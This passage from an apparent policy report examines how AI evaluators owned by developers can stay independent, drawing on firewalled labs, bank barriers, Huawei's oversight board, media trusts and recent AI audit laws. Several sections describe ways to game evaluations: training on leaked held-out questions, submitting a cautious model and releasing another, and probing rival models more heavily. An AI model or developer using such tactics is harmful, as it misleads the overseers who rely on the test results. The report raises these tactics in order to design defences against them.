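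A separate proposal that three federal agencies made in January 2025 could matter more. It would name the three kinds of conflict in the regulation, as a 2022 law requires, according to the Federal Register (2025). It would also let officials accept impaired objectivity where only the government could be harmed, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. An agency might then hire a developer-owned evaluator to test a model for the agency's own use, but the exception might not cover a comparison with rivals' models, which could harm those rivals too. The rewrite does not adopt this proposal and leaves the subject to later policy, according to the Department of Commerce (2025).

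### Laboratories owned by the manufacturers they test

Another US law allows a manufacturer's own laboratory to test its products if the laboratory has a firewall. Certain children's products need safety tests from an outside laboratory. Under the rule *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Federal Register, 2013), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can still accept a laboratory that a manufacturer owns, manages or controls. The CPSC must first issue an order with specific findings about the laboratory's protections against undue influence, and it then calls the laboratory "firewalled". Because the rule also covers management and control, a manufacturer can't avoid it simply by holding few shares.

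To get this status, a laboratory must submit its written policies along with the usual proof of competence. According to the text of the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the policies must explain how the laboratory will protect test results from the manufacturer and other interested parties. They must also require the laboratory to notify the CPSC immediately of any attempt to influence the results. If a laboratory fails to cooperate with an investigation, the CPSC can suspend it, and its tests then no longer count.

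Manufacturers have duties of their own under *16 C.F.R. § 1107.24*. Company officials must state in writing that undue influence on a laboratory is unacceptable. Relevant staff must attend training, sign a statement that they attended, and retrain when the requirements change substantially. Like the laboratory, the manufacturer must tell the CPSC immediately about attempts at undue influence. Someone who pressures a laboratory could therefore be reported by colleagues as well as by the laboratory.

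These rules seem to conflict with GAO's view that a firewall doesn't cure impaired objectivity, since the laboratory still belongs to the company whose product it tests. The nature of the work explains much of the difference. A laboratory that measures a chemical in a toy follows a set method, and another laboratory can buy the same toy and repeat the test. Lewin, by contrast, had to judge whether a bidder's plan to control health costs would succeed.

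The laboratory scheme would suit AI tests that have fixed questions, automatic marking and a model that others can test. It would work poorly where the evaluator decides how hard to probe an unreleased model or whether a safeguard is good enough. An AI version would also need an authority like the CPSC, which grants the status, receives the reports of pressure and can withdraw its acceptance. In the Aetna case, by contrast, the companies with the conflict described it and designed the remedy themselves.

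### Whether information barriers hold

Banks provide evidence on whether a firewall can stop information from spreading. A bank that lends to a company often learns about its plans before the public does. European Union law bans trading on such inside information, but the bank may trade the company's shares if effective barriers keep the information from its traders. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, updated July 2026) examines whether these barriers work in Germany.

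The researchers combined the central bank's register of loans with the financial regulator's record of every trade by banks with a German licence. The data run from 2012 to 2017 and include about 168 million trades around 39,994 company events, such as profit warnings and mergers. They compared how different banks traded before the same event, and compared each bank's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in shares of similar companies.

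A bank trades in the right direction around an event if, for example, it buys before good news and sells afterwards. Tossing a coin for each trade would achieve this 25% of the time, and banks overall managed it 25.7% of the time. When a bank had a close lending relationship with the company, the probability rose by 6.2 percentage points for unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%. Each such relationship earned the bank roughly €400,000 in extra trading profit a quarter.

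The banks' advantage appeared only while the lending relationship was active. If it came from understanding borrowers' businesses better, it should have lasted for a while after the relationship ended. Some events, such as joint ventures, involved both a borrower and a second company to which the bank had no lending tie. Banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the second company's shares in the right direction around these events, but showed no such skill around that company's other events.

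Some of the leaked information may reach traders through risk managers, who sit above the barrier. Regulators require banks to manage risk centrally, so these managers see both loans and trades. If they lower the limit on a borrower's shares because they have learned that it is about to announce bad news, traders can guess why without being told. Consistent with this, Haselmann and colleagues found that banks were more likely to close positions that would have lost money on a borrower's coming news, though they note that direct leaks could produce the same pattern.

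The banks also seemed to be trying to avoid attention. They built up profitable positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades, and the effect disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%, which supervisors would be most likely to examine. Other traders seem to have noticed anyway, since they gave these banks worse prices on borrowers' shares in private deals, where they knew which bank was trading.

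The evidence is mixed, and it is indirect because outsiders cannot see information cross a bank's internal barriers. An earlier study by Griffin and colleagues (2012), which Haselmann and colleagues cite, found little sign that investment banks advising on takeovers used what they knew when trading for clients or making markets. The German study by Haselmann and colleagues covers banks' trading on their own account, where the bank keeps the profit.

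AI evaluators are smaller than banks and may be easier to separate from their owners. But bank traders face criminal law and a regulator that receives a record of every trade. An engineer who learns that a rival's model is weak at some task and changes a training run in response leaves no comparable record.

### Custody of held-out test sets

Secret test questions need stricter protection than other files, because the owner can use them without leaving much trace. Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions and its owner's model can answer 60% of them. If 30 questions leak into the training data and the model learns to answer them all correctly, it should still get 60% of the other 170 right, or 102. Its score rises to 132 out of 200, or 66%, while an equally capable rival stays at 60%.

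The evaluator could compare this score with one from 200 fresh questions of equal difficulty. But a six-point gap between two tests of that size can easily arise by chance, so it would not prove a leak. An owner that used only a few leaked questions would be hard to catch.

Storing the test materials securely is the simpler part of custody. The evaluator can encrypt the questions, answers and scoring rules, and leave the encryption keys with a custodian outside the corporate group. It can require two people, one from outside the group, to unlock the full set. It can also plant a few questions whose recorded answers are deliberately wrong in an unusual way. A model that gives the same wrong answers has probably trained on the recorded ones.

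Test questions are harder to keep from the owner when the evaluator has to show them to the owner's model. If the evaluator tests the model through the owner's ordinary online service, every question arrives on the owner's servers, and a barrier around the evaluator's offices can't prevent this. The owner could promise to delete the questions, but outsiders would find it hard to verify that it had. It is better to run the model on computers that a third party controls, where the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. Google DeepMind's pilot with hidden test prompts shows that a developer can agree to such terms.

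Where this isn't possible, the evaluator should treat any question it has sent to a developer as exposed. It could split the question set into batches, use a new batch for each important release and record which developers have received which questions. This is expensive because experts have to write the replacements. Rival developers still have a reason to insist on it, because otherwise their models would be compared with the owner's on questions the owner may already have seen.

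An expert who writes test questions for the evaluator and prepares training data for its owner could reuse an idea without copying a file. The staff list should therefore include freelance question writers, and the evaluator should bar them from similar work for the owner while their questions are in use.

### A developer that tests itself and a rival

Suppose a developer called Alder owns an evaluator that tests Alder's models and those of a rival, Birch. Before each release, the evaluator checks whether the model can write malicious software. It also publishes a list that ranks the models by coding ability. Assume the firewall has all the parts described above and that everyone follows the rules.

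When Alder owns an evaluator that is testing Birch's model, a firewall can stop Alder's engineers from opening Birch's files or contacting the people who do. Indirect signals are harder to block. Alder's finance department needs the evaluator's accounts, and a sudden rise in computing costs could reveal that Birch is about to release a model. Alder's security team may want to monitor every AI agent in the group, including Birch's model during a test. Like risk managers in a bank, both departments have reasons to see information from behind the firewall. To limit what they learn about Birch, the evaluator can report its costs as quarterly totals, buy its computing power from someone other than Alder and hire its own security firm.

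None of this changes what Alder gains from the results. Suppose both models have a 5% chance of producing working malicious software on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 87% for 40. If the evaluator makes 10 attempts with Alder's model and 40 with Birch's, it will probably report that only Birch's model is dangerous. Both reports could accurately describe what the evaluator saw, without any information having crossed the firewall.

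| Possible event | Does the firewall stop it? |
|---|---|
| Alder's engineers read Birch's scores or the weaknesses in its safeguards | Yes, if the systems are separate and staff follow the contact rule |
| Alder guesses Birch's release date from the evaluator's costs | Only if Alder sees delayed totals and doesn't supply the computing power |
| Alder trains its model on the test questions | Only if the questions stay secret during testing as well as in storage |
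| An Alder manager asks for a kinder report | Partly: the contact rule forbids it and staff can report it outside the group |
| The evaluator probes Alder's model less thoroughly | No |
| The evaluator chooses new tests that suit Alder's models | No |
| Alder cuts the evaluator's budget after a bad result | No |

Other rules can reduce some of the remaining risks. The evaluator can set the same number of attempts for both models in advance. It can also hide the models' names from the people who mark the answers. Hiding them from the people who run the tests is harder, since they need to know how to operate each model. Even with these rules, someone has to choose the tests and decide which surprising results to recheck.

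Alder could also have a different organisation test its models and have its own evaluator test only Birch's. In the Aetna case, the agency similarly had another consultant score part of the mental health bids, but Lewin's staff still challenged those scores in meetings, and some changed. A complete separation would prevent that, but Alder would still gain from a harsh report on Birch. To remove this interest, the evaluator would have to stop testing all of Alder's competitors.

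## Boards, trusts and special shares that protect an acquired evaluator

Even with a perfect firewall, Alder could still cut its evaluator's budget or replace the person who runs it. Governance arrangements can take some of these decisions away from the owner by giving an outside board final authority over methods, publication and the dismissal of the chief evaluator, or by giving an outsider a share that carries a veto. How well they work depends on who can change the rules, and even a board of respected outsiders offers little protection if the owner can dismiss its members.

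### The Huawei centre in Britain

The closest precedent for a developer-owned AI evaluator is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened it in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to reduce the risks of using Huawei equipment in the country's networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and worked within a budget agreed with Huawei. Its staff looked for weaknesses in Huawei's products and reported them to the government and to the network operators that used the equipment.

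An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. Its chair was Ciaran Martin, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included Huawei managers, government officials and representatives of the operators BT and Vodafone. According to the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Huawei could therefore dispute a criticism but not veto it.

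GCHQ also led the selection of the centre's senior staff, so Huawei could not appoint a lenient manager. The operators, the NCSC and the centre jointly chose which products to test, and an NCSC technical director approved the final programme. Every year, government experts reviewed whether the centre's staff were competent.

All HCSEC staff needed Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services must hold. Recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* reports that three recruits failed the vetting in the year it covers and that the centre removed them. Another failed the following year. The requirement slowed hiring, and the centre had only 38 staff at the end of 2018.

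Each year, the board also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, and the auditors held security clearances. They examined the centre's finances, hiring, purchasing, choice of products and reporting, as well as whether Huawei supplied what the centre asked for. They found no major concerns in either year, but they found some gaps. In the 2018 report, for example, they noted that the centre had no record of the NCSC approving its test plan.

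The auditors also found that Huawei sometimes delivered equipment late. The agreed limits were 12 weeks for hardware and 30 days for source code. The auditors treated the delays as a minor matter at first and as a low-rated weakness a year later. The centre's schedule had some slack, so the delays did not necessarily hold up its work. A similar delay could prevent an AI evaluator from testing a model if the test was planned for a few days before release.

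The audit excluded physical access to the centre and electronic access to its computer systems, both of which a firewall should cover, so a clean result did not rule out that Huawei's headquarters could read the centre's files. It also left the quality of the technical work to the government's own review.

### What the centre found

The centre severely criticised its owner. In July 2018, the board reported that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the national security risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that Huawei planned to keep some products in service beyond 2020, when important software they used from other suppliers would lose its existing support.

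The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it reviewed matched the software in Huawei's products. Network equipment runs machine instructions compiled from source code, so the centre tried to rebuild products from the source and compare the results with the software Huawei distributed. Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same result twice. The board had earlier reported that Huawei's headquarters was sending the centre only part of the code in its repositories. Huawei then sent all the code again, and the centre noticed that the new packages contained more than the earlier ones.

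A developer that chooses which version of a model an AI evaluator receives could submit a cautious version and release a more capable one, or change the safeguards after the test. An independent board can't tell from the test results alone whether this has happened. The evaluator needs a way to confirm that the released system matches the one it tested, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' files.

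The 2019 report was harsher. The NCSC found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The centre had completed 39 product evaluations during 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Huawei proposed spending $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board said Huawei had not yet specified what activities the money would fund, and that similar promises, first made in 2012, had brought no discernible improvement.

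Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to both reports. After the second, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed in a published response (Huawei, 2019) that the report showed the company's equipment had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system). This claim went further than the evidence. The NCSC had said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, but the board also said that nobody could be confident the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. An AI developer might similarly turn a limited finding into a general claim of safety, but publishing the full report allows readers to notice.

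The board had no power over purchases. One operator installed a product despite problems the centre had found. It expected to upgrade to a later version but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report. In 2020, the auditors again found no major concern about independence and the board again gave only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The centre was independent enough to find faults year after year, but it could not make its owner fix them.

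### Why Huawei accepted the arrangement

Huawei would have risked its British business if it had closed the centre, withheld its code or dismissed the managers, because the government could shut it out of the market. The government used this power in July 2020, when it banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of the year and told them to remove what they already had by 2027. The immediate cause was US sanctions that affected Huawei's supply of chips, so the ban was not simply a response to the centre's reports.

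The government also had experts who could judge the centre's work, and the operators could use the findings to manage their networks. The centre asked fairly concrete questions, such as whether a program contained a known type of error. It is harder to determine whether an AI model would deceive its developer, so a government overseeing an AI evaluator would need experts who could challenge the evaluator's reasoning as well as check its results.

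Few governments have as much power over leading AI developers as Britain had over its foreign telecoms supplier. Britain could buy equipment from other foreign suppliers, but a government that excluded a leading domestic AI developer would harm its own industry, and its agencies and businesses might depend on that developer's models. A large customer could set similar conditions in its contracts, but the developer could choose to lose that customer. Unless an outside party can seriously penalise the owner, the owner can close an evaluator whose criticism it objects to.

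The centre also helped Huawei's engineers correct the faults it found, which was one of the board's formal objectives. This was useful to its owner, but the centre's staff could end up judging repairs they had helped to design. Goodfire's work at OpenAI carries the same risk. At the Huawei centre, people who did not work for Huawei provided a check through the NCSC's separate technical review.

### The Dow Jones committee

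News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media company, accepted an editorial committee when it bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2007. The Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for about a century, made the committee a condition of supporting the sale. Unlike the Huawei board, the committee had no government backing.

The form of agreement between News Corporation, Dow Jones and the committee provided for five members independent of both companies and of the Murdoch and Bancroft families. The members would choose their own successors, and News Corporation could not unreasonably refuse them. The committee sat outside the companies' boards and had "perpetual existence". News Corporation therefore could not remove it by electing new directors, as it could have with an ordinary board committee.

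No one could appoint or remove the newspaper's managing editor or editorial page editor without the committee's approval. In some circumstances, this also applied to the managing editor of the company's news agency. Major cuts to an editor's pay or duties counted as removal if they might force the editor out. Editors controlled news decisions and could take disputes to the committee, which could publish its conclusions in the *Journal*. But the owner had the final decision on budgets.

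The arrangement failed its first serious test within months. In April 2008, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, agreed to resign, and the committee learned of it only afterwards. Murdoch telephoned the members on April 21, according to *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008), a commentary in the Columbia Journalism Review. Brauchli said he had not thought the agreement required him to report a voluntary resignation. The committee replied that the late notice "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", but it saw no practical way to "unresign" him.

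Accounts differ on how far the owner had interfered. In his resignation letter, which Talking Biz News published, Brauchli wrote that the new managers had not imposed political or business views on the paper's coverage. A later commentary in CJR described him as leaving in return for compensation after losing much of his role. Both accounts could be true, since an owner can replace an editor without asking for a particular article. The committee promised to be more active in choosing his successor, according to Newswatch (2008), and then approved Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had already appointed as the paper's publisher.

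In 2011, after the phone-hacking scandal at News Corporation's British newspapers, the committee said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at Dow Jones, according to Insurance Journal (2011). That may have been correct, but a brief statement gives outsiders little to check. The Huawei board, by contrast, published its terms of reference, its auditors' findings and much of the technical evidence.

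An acquired AI evaluator could have a similar board with power over its methods, publication and the chief evaluator's dismissal. To avoid the gap at Dow Jones, the agreement should require the owner to notify the board before discussing the chief evaluator's departure, even a voluntary one. Board members could then interview the chief evaluator in private, and the owner would need their approval for any severance payment. The board could also choose the temporary replacement and publish the circumstances of the departure, though it could not force anyone to stay.

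The board would also need some control over money. An owner that cannot dismiss the chief evaluator could still halve the computing budget, which would make every test less thorough. The sale agreement could set a minimum budget for several years, linked to the number of models the evaluator must test. The sellers are well placed to demand this before they sign, but afterwards they may have no shares and little reason to go to court. The board therefore needs money for lawyers and its own right to enforce the agreement.

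### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters used a special share to protect its independence. In 1941, its newspaper owners adopted principles that included a rule that no single interest, group or faction should control the agency. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, a new company, whose directors are called trustees, received a single "Founders Share" with powers to defend these principles.

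Reuters' special share limited any other shareholder to 15% of the company. If someone acquired or tried to acquire 30% or more, the trustees could cast enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution, according to Thomson and Reuters' *Recommended Transaction*, the 2007 announcement of their merger. The limits were in the company's constitution, so they applied even to investors who had never signed an agreement with the trustees.

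To enforce the 15% limit in the new Canadian parent company, the merger plan would multiply all other shareholders' votes by one million if one shareholder reached the limit. Someone with 20 of 100 shares would then have 20 votes against 80 million, and so almost no say in the company.

The trustees nevertheless allowed the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, to own about 53% of the merged company, Thomson Reuters. Woodbridge was exempt from the ownership limits as long as the family controlled it. Unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses" through its principles, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007). The trustees thought the merger would help secure the agency's finances and accepted the family's assurances, according to a pamphlet from the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018).

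In return, Woodbridge promised to vote its shares in line with the principles. A draft agreement between Reuters Founders Share Company and Woodbridge (2008) required Woodbridge to tell the trustees how it planned to vote at least ten days before a shareholders' meeting. If the trustees objected and the two sides could not agree, the dispute would go to binding arbitration, and Woodbridge could not vote on the matter in the meantime. Woodbridge also needed the trustees' consent to sell a large block of shares to a buyer they had not approved.

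These were real restrictions, but they covered votes at shareholders' meetings. Directors and managers make most of a company's decisions, and Woodbridge could nominate the chairman and supplied four of the first 15 directors. The trustees had given up a firm limit on ownership in exchange for a promise about how the owner would behave.

The Thomson Reuters trustees later gained more power over the news business. In 2018, the company sold a majority of its financial data business to funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone and agreed, as part of the deal, that any sale of the news business would need the trustees' consent. Their chairman had already told The Baron (2013) that he would recommend using the Founders Share to block such a sale. But the company only has to consult the trustees on choosing or removing the editor-in-chief, so they have less say in that decision than the Dow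 Jones committee does.

The founders of an AI evaluator could give a special share to a foundation that has no ties to developers. The share could carry a veto over selling the company to a developer, changing the publication rules or closing a benchmark. The veto should also cover selling the test sets and transferring staff to the owner, because the owner could otherwise strip the company of both without amending its constitution. The Thomson merger shows that the holder of such a share can waive the protection for reasons that seem good at the time. The constitution could require the holder to give public notice and get the consent of a second body, such as a government testing institute, before any waiver.

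### Accounting firms with outside investors

Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, can invest in accounting firms without directly owning the part that audits. In the United States, licensed accountants must own a majority of any firm that issues audit reports, so the firm splits in two. The licensed partners keep the audit firm, and the investors buy a service company that does the tax and consulting work and supplies the audit firm with staff, offices and technology for a fee.

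Under this split, the people who sign each audit can lose their licences for misconduct. But the audit firm may be unable to work without the service company, which would let the investors put pressure on the firm without owning a share of it. Suppose the audit firm earns $10 million a year and pays the service company $8 million for staff and computers. If the investors raise that charge to $9.5 million, the partners' income before other costs falls from $2 million to $500,000.

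Regulators worry that such pressure could lead firms to spend less on difficult audits, especially if the fund plans to sell within a few years. They also worry that the audit firm may end up auditing a company the same investors own. The partners often hold shares in the service company too, which gives them a personal interest in its profits.

An AI evaluator could copy the split by letting its researchers own the firm that signs the findings while investors own the computing and software business. This would let it raise money for expensive tests. The researchers would need a long, fixed-price contract with the investors' business and a right to buy services elsewhere. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accountant's licence, so a researcher who gave in to the investors would have less to lose than an auditor.

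### The legal forms of evaluators

The table compares the five main arrangements. The details depend on the country and on the documents the parties sign.

| Arrangement | Source of its legal force | How an owner or buyer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board with power over findings | A contract that the board can enforce | Cut the budget, pay the chief evaluator to leave or persuade the board to accept weaker terms |
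| Special share with a veto | The company's constitution | Persuade the holder to waive the veto or move the work elsewhere if the veto does not cover this |
| Trust that holds the votes | The trust deed and the trustees' legal duties | Use any power in the deed to replace the trustees or end the trust, or withhold money |
| Nonprofit | Its founding documents and the law on charities | Buy its assets at a fair price or hire its staff |
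| Public benefit corporation | Company law and its stated public purpose | Vote to remove the public purpose |

Under a trust, an investor could receive all of an evaluator's profits while trustees held all the votes, chose the directors and had a duty to protect the evaluator's independence. Some investors will accept shares without votes, as Meta did with Scale AI. But the trustees cannot make the investor provide more money unless it has promised to, so an evaluator that runs short of money may have to accept new terms.

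A nonprofit's directors may not distribute its profits to private owners. Transluce and METR are nonprofits, so they have no shares that a developer could buy. In the United States, state officials can go to court if a charity's directors sell its assets too cheaply or use them for private gain. But directors may still sell test software at a fair price, and the law does not guarantee that they will publish a critical report if a major donor objects.

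A public benefit corporation is an ordinary company with shareholders, but its directors must balance profit against a public purpose stated in its founding documents. In Delaware, a majority of shareholders can vote to remove the public purpose, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting it. A developer that bought the whole company would be the only shareholder, so it could remove the purpose, and nobody else could sue.

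Goodfire has raised money from investors, so a developer could buy its shares even if its founding documents include a public purpose. Apollo Research started under fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity holds a project's money and signs its contracts. Such a project can later become a separate charity or a company with shareholders. Customers should therefore check an evaluator's current registration and founding documents before relying on its reputation as a nonprofit.

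### How a nonprofit can lose its staff

A developer can take over most of a nonprofit's ability to evaluate models without breaking the rules that protect the nonprofit's assets. Suppose a nonprofit has 12 senior researchers and each embedded assessment needs two, so it can run six at once. A developer pays the nonprofit $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its testing software and hires nine of the 12 researchers.

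If $20 million is a fair price, the directors have protected the charity's assets. The money stays with the nonprofit, which also keeps its name, its test sets and the right to license the software to others. But the three remaining researchers can run only one assessment at a time. The nonprofit could use the money to hire replacements, but few people have the necessary experience, and the developer may be able to pay them more.

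California generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The nonprofit could instead ask each developer to promise not to recruit the staff who assess it. Agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers can break competition law, so the promise would have to cover only the people on a particular assessment and last only a short period. It would also bind only the developers that signed it.

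Higher salaries and long-term funding would give researchers more reason to stay. The nonprofit could also keep instructions that a new team could follow and make sure several people understand each test. These measures would let the nonprofit recover sooner, though they would not stop a determined developer.

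## Legal limits on who may own an evaluator

A board or a special share protects an evaluator only if someone set it up before the sale, whereas a law can apply to every sale. Such a law can forbid developers from buying evaluators, or allow the purchase but bar the evaluator's work from counting as independent afterwards. The main AI laws passed so far do not forbid these purchases. At most, they limit who may carry out audits that the law requires or a state recognises.

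### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House had passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether a large developer is complying with the law's safety rules. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

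The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The rule has no minimum, so a small stake seems to be enough, and it doesn't matter whether the shares carry votes. It would stop Meta from hiring Scale AI as its auditor while Meta holds its 49% non-voting stake.

The Act does not define "financial interest". It allows the developer to pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, so the rule can't forbid an ordinary audit fee. It is less clear whether the rule forbids other ties. If Anthropic hired Faculty for the Illinois audit, for example, Faculty's parent company, Accenture, would still earn money by installing Anthropic's models. The state's Attorney General could argue that this is a financial interest, and Anthropic could reply that the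 rule covers only shares and similar investments.

The ownership rule may also not apply when a holding company owns both a developer and an auditor, because neither subsidiary would own any part of the other. The Act defines an "affiliate" as a person or company that controls another, is controlled by it or has the same controller. It uses this definition to add up a developer's revenue but not to decide who may audit the developer. A court might still find that such an audit failed the Act's requirement to be "independent", but it would have to do so without relying on the ownership rule.

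The rule also covers only the developer under audit. If Meta bought an auditor, Google could still hire it to examine Google's safety practices. The Act would let Google require the auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they copied, but it does not bar an auditor whose owner would gain from a harsh report.

Nobody has to tell the state when an auditor changes owners. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts among the staff involved, but it need not list the auditor's shareholders. The Act does require a privately held developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. To find an investor who owns part of both companies, the state would also need a list of the auditor's owners.

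The Act does not make clear whether an auditor would have to stop if the developer bought it during an audit. The developer would need a different auditor the following year, because it would otherwise be hiring a company it owned. The Act has no rule on audits completed before the purchase, so a favourable report published in March would stay on the developer's website after a purchase in April, and nobody would have to check it again.

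Only the Attorney General can enforce these rules in court. The penalty for failing to have an independent audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue above $500 million could easily afford either.

### California's register and its verification organisations

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. The agency must write the rules for granting and withdrawing this status by January 1, 2028.

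The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an organisation has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates". An evaluator wholly owned by a developer would almost certainly fail this test when assessing its owner, because the owner could choose its managers. Because the test includes affiliates, it also covers some corporate groups that the Illinois rule might miss. But a 10% shareholder with no board seat may not create any management dependence. SB 813 sets no ownership threshold, although the agency could add one to its criteria.

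A recognised organisation must report changes in its governance policies and sources of funding that bear on its independence, but only once a year. If it filed its report on June 1 and a developer bought it on June 15, the state might not learn of the purchase for more than 11 months. The agency could try to prevent this delay by making prompt notice a condition of recognition.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's status that take account of "conflicts of interest that impair independence". An organisation that is bought could therefore lose its status, but not automatically. SB 813 has no rule on the reports an organisation completed before it was sold. Those reports could matter in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer could present a favourable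 audit by an organisation it had since bought, and the other side would have to discover the purchase and explain why it mattered.

The other bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

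An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors, with an exception, from auditing a company in which they had a financial interest, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature. Another version, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, restricted audits where the audited company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Industry associations opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. These drafts do not show what registered auditors must do now. The ban on financial interests covered an auditor that owned part of a developer, but not a developer that owned part of an auditor, as happens in an acquisition. A rule needs to cover both, as the Illinois one does.

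### New York and the bills in Congress

New York's law on frontier models has no comparable rule. The revised text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports and disclosures by developers, but none on auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. The Act therefore gives evaluators no official status that they could lose if a developer or investor buys them.

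The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced by members of both parties in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. The summary by Kalkar and colleagues mentions no limit on who may own a licensed organisation, no duty to report a sale and no rule on assessments done before one. The government could at least withdraw an organisation's licence. Congress could also require organisations to get the department's approval before a change of ownership, as regulators do in banking.

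A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. It would also override some state AI laws. If the Illinois audit requirement were among them, the ban on financial interests could disappear unless Congress wrote its own. The Illinois Act allows developers to comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A federal law that allowed developers to own their auditors would probably not qualify.

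An Ohio bill comes closer to covering ownership by competitors. To get a voluntary licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, not just of the company it assesses. The state could revoke the licence if that independence were compromised.

### Notified bodies and the code of practice in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but they apply to a different kind of assessment. A "notified body", usually a private organisation approved by a national authority, must certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems, before they can go on sale. Frontier models do not need this certificate on the basis of capability alone.

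Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. A developer that bought a notified body could not use it to assess its own systems or those of its rivals. The body, its senior managers and its assessment staff also may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting work that conflicts with their independence. Article 31 sets no percentage threshold for minority stakes, so the national authority would have to judge whether a particular investor threatened the body's independence.

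The Act has no specific rule on acquisitions. But Article 45 requires a notified body to tell its national authority about anything that affects the conditions for its approval, and a purchase by a developer clearly would. If the authority has reason to think that the body no longer qualifies, Article 36 requires it to investigate without delay. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval, in which case the body must inform its clients within ten days.

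Article 36 also covers past work, which the American laws do not. The authority must examine how the loss of approval affects the body's certificates and require the body to withdraw any it should not have issued. If the authority withdraws the approval completely, the remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems and completes its own assessment within a year.

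Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice. As Charnock and colleagues note, the code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer's subsidiary is not external, so it should not count. The appendix containing this rule does not limit minority stakes, require evaluators to report a new owner, or cover evaluations completed before the ownership changed.

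The appendix allows a developer to go without an outside evaluator if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In a field with few qualified teams, each acquisition makes this exception easier to use. A developer could add to the shortage by buying one of these teams.

| Law or code | May a developer own the evaluator that assesses it? | Does a minority stake count? | Must someone report a new owner? | Effect on status and past work |
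|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, with no minimum, if the developer holds it | No | Developer needs another auditor for its next audit; no rule on past audits |
| California SB 813 | Probably not | Only if it creates dependence or control | Yes, in a yearly report, if it affects independence | Agency may suspend or end recognition; no rule on past audits |
| New York RAISE Act | No rule | No rule | No | No official status; no rule on past work |
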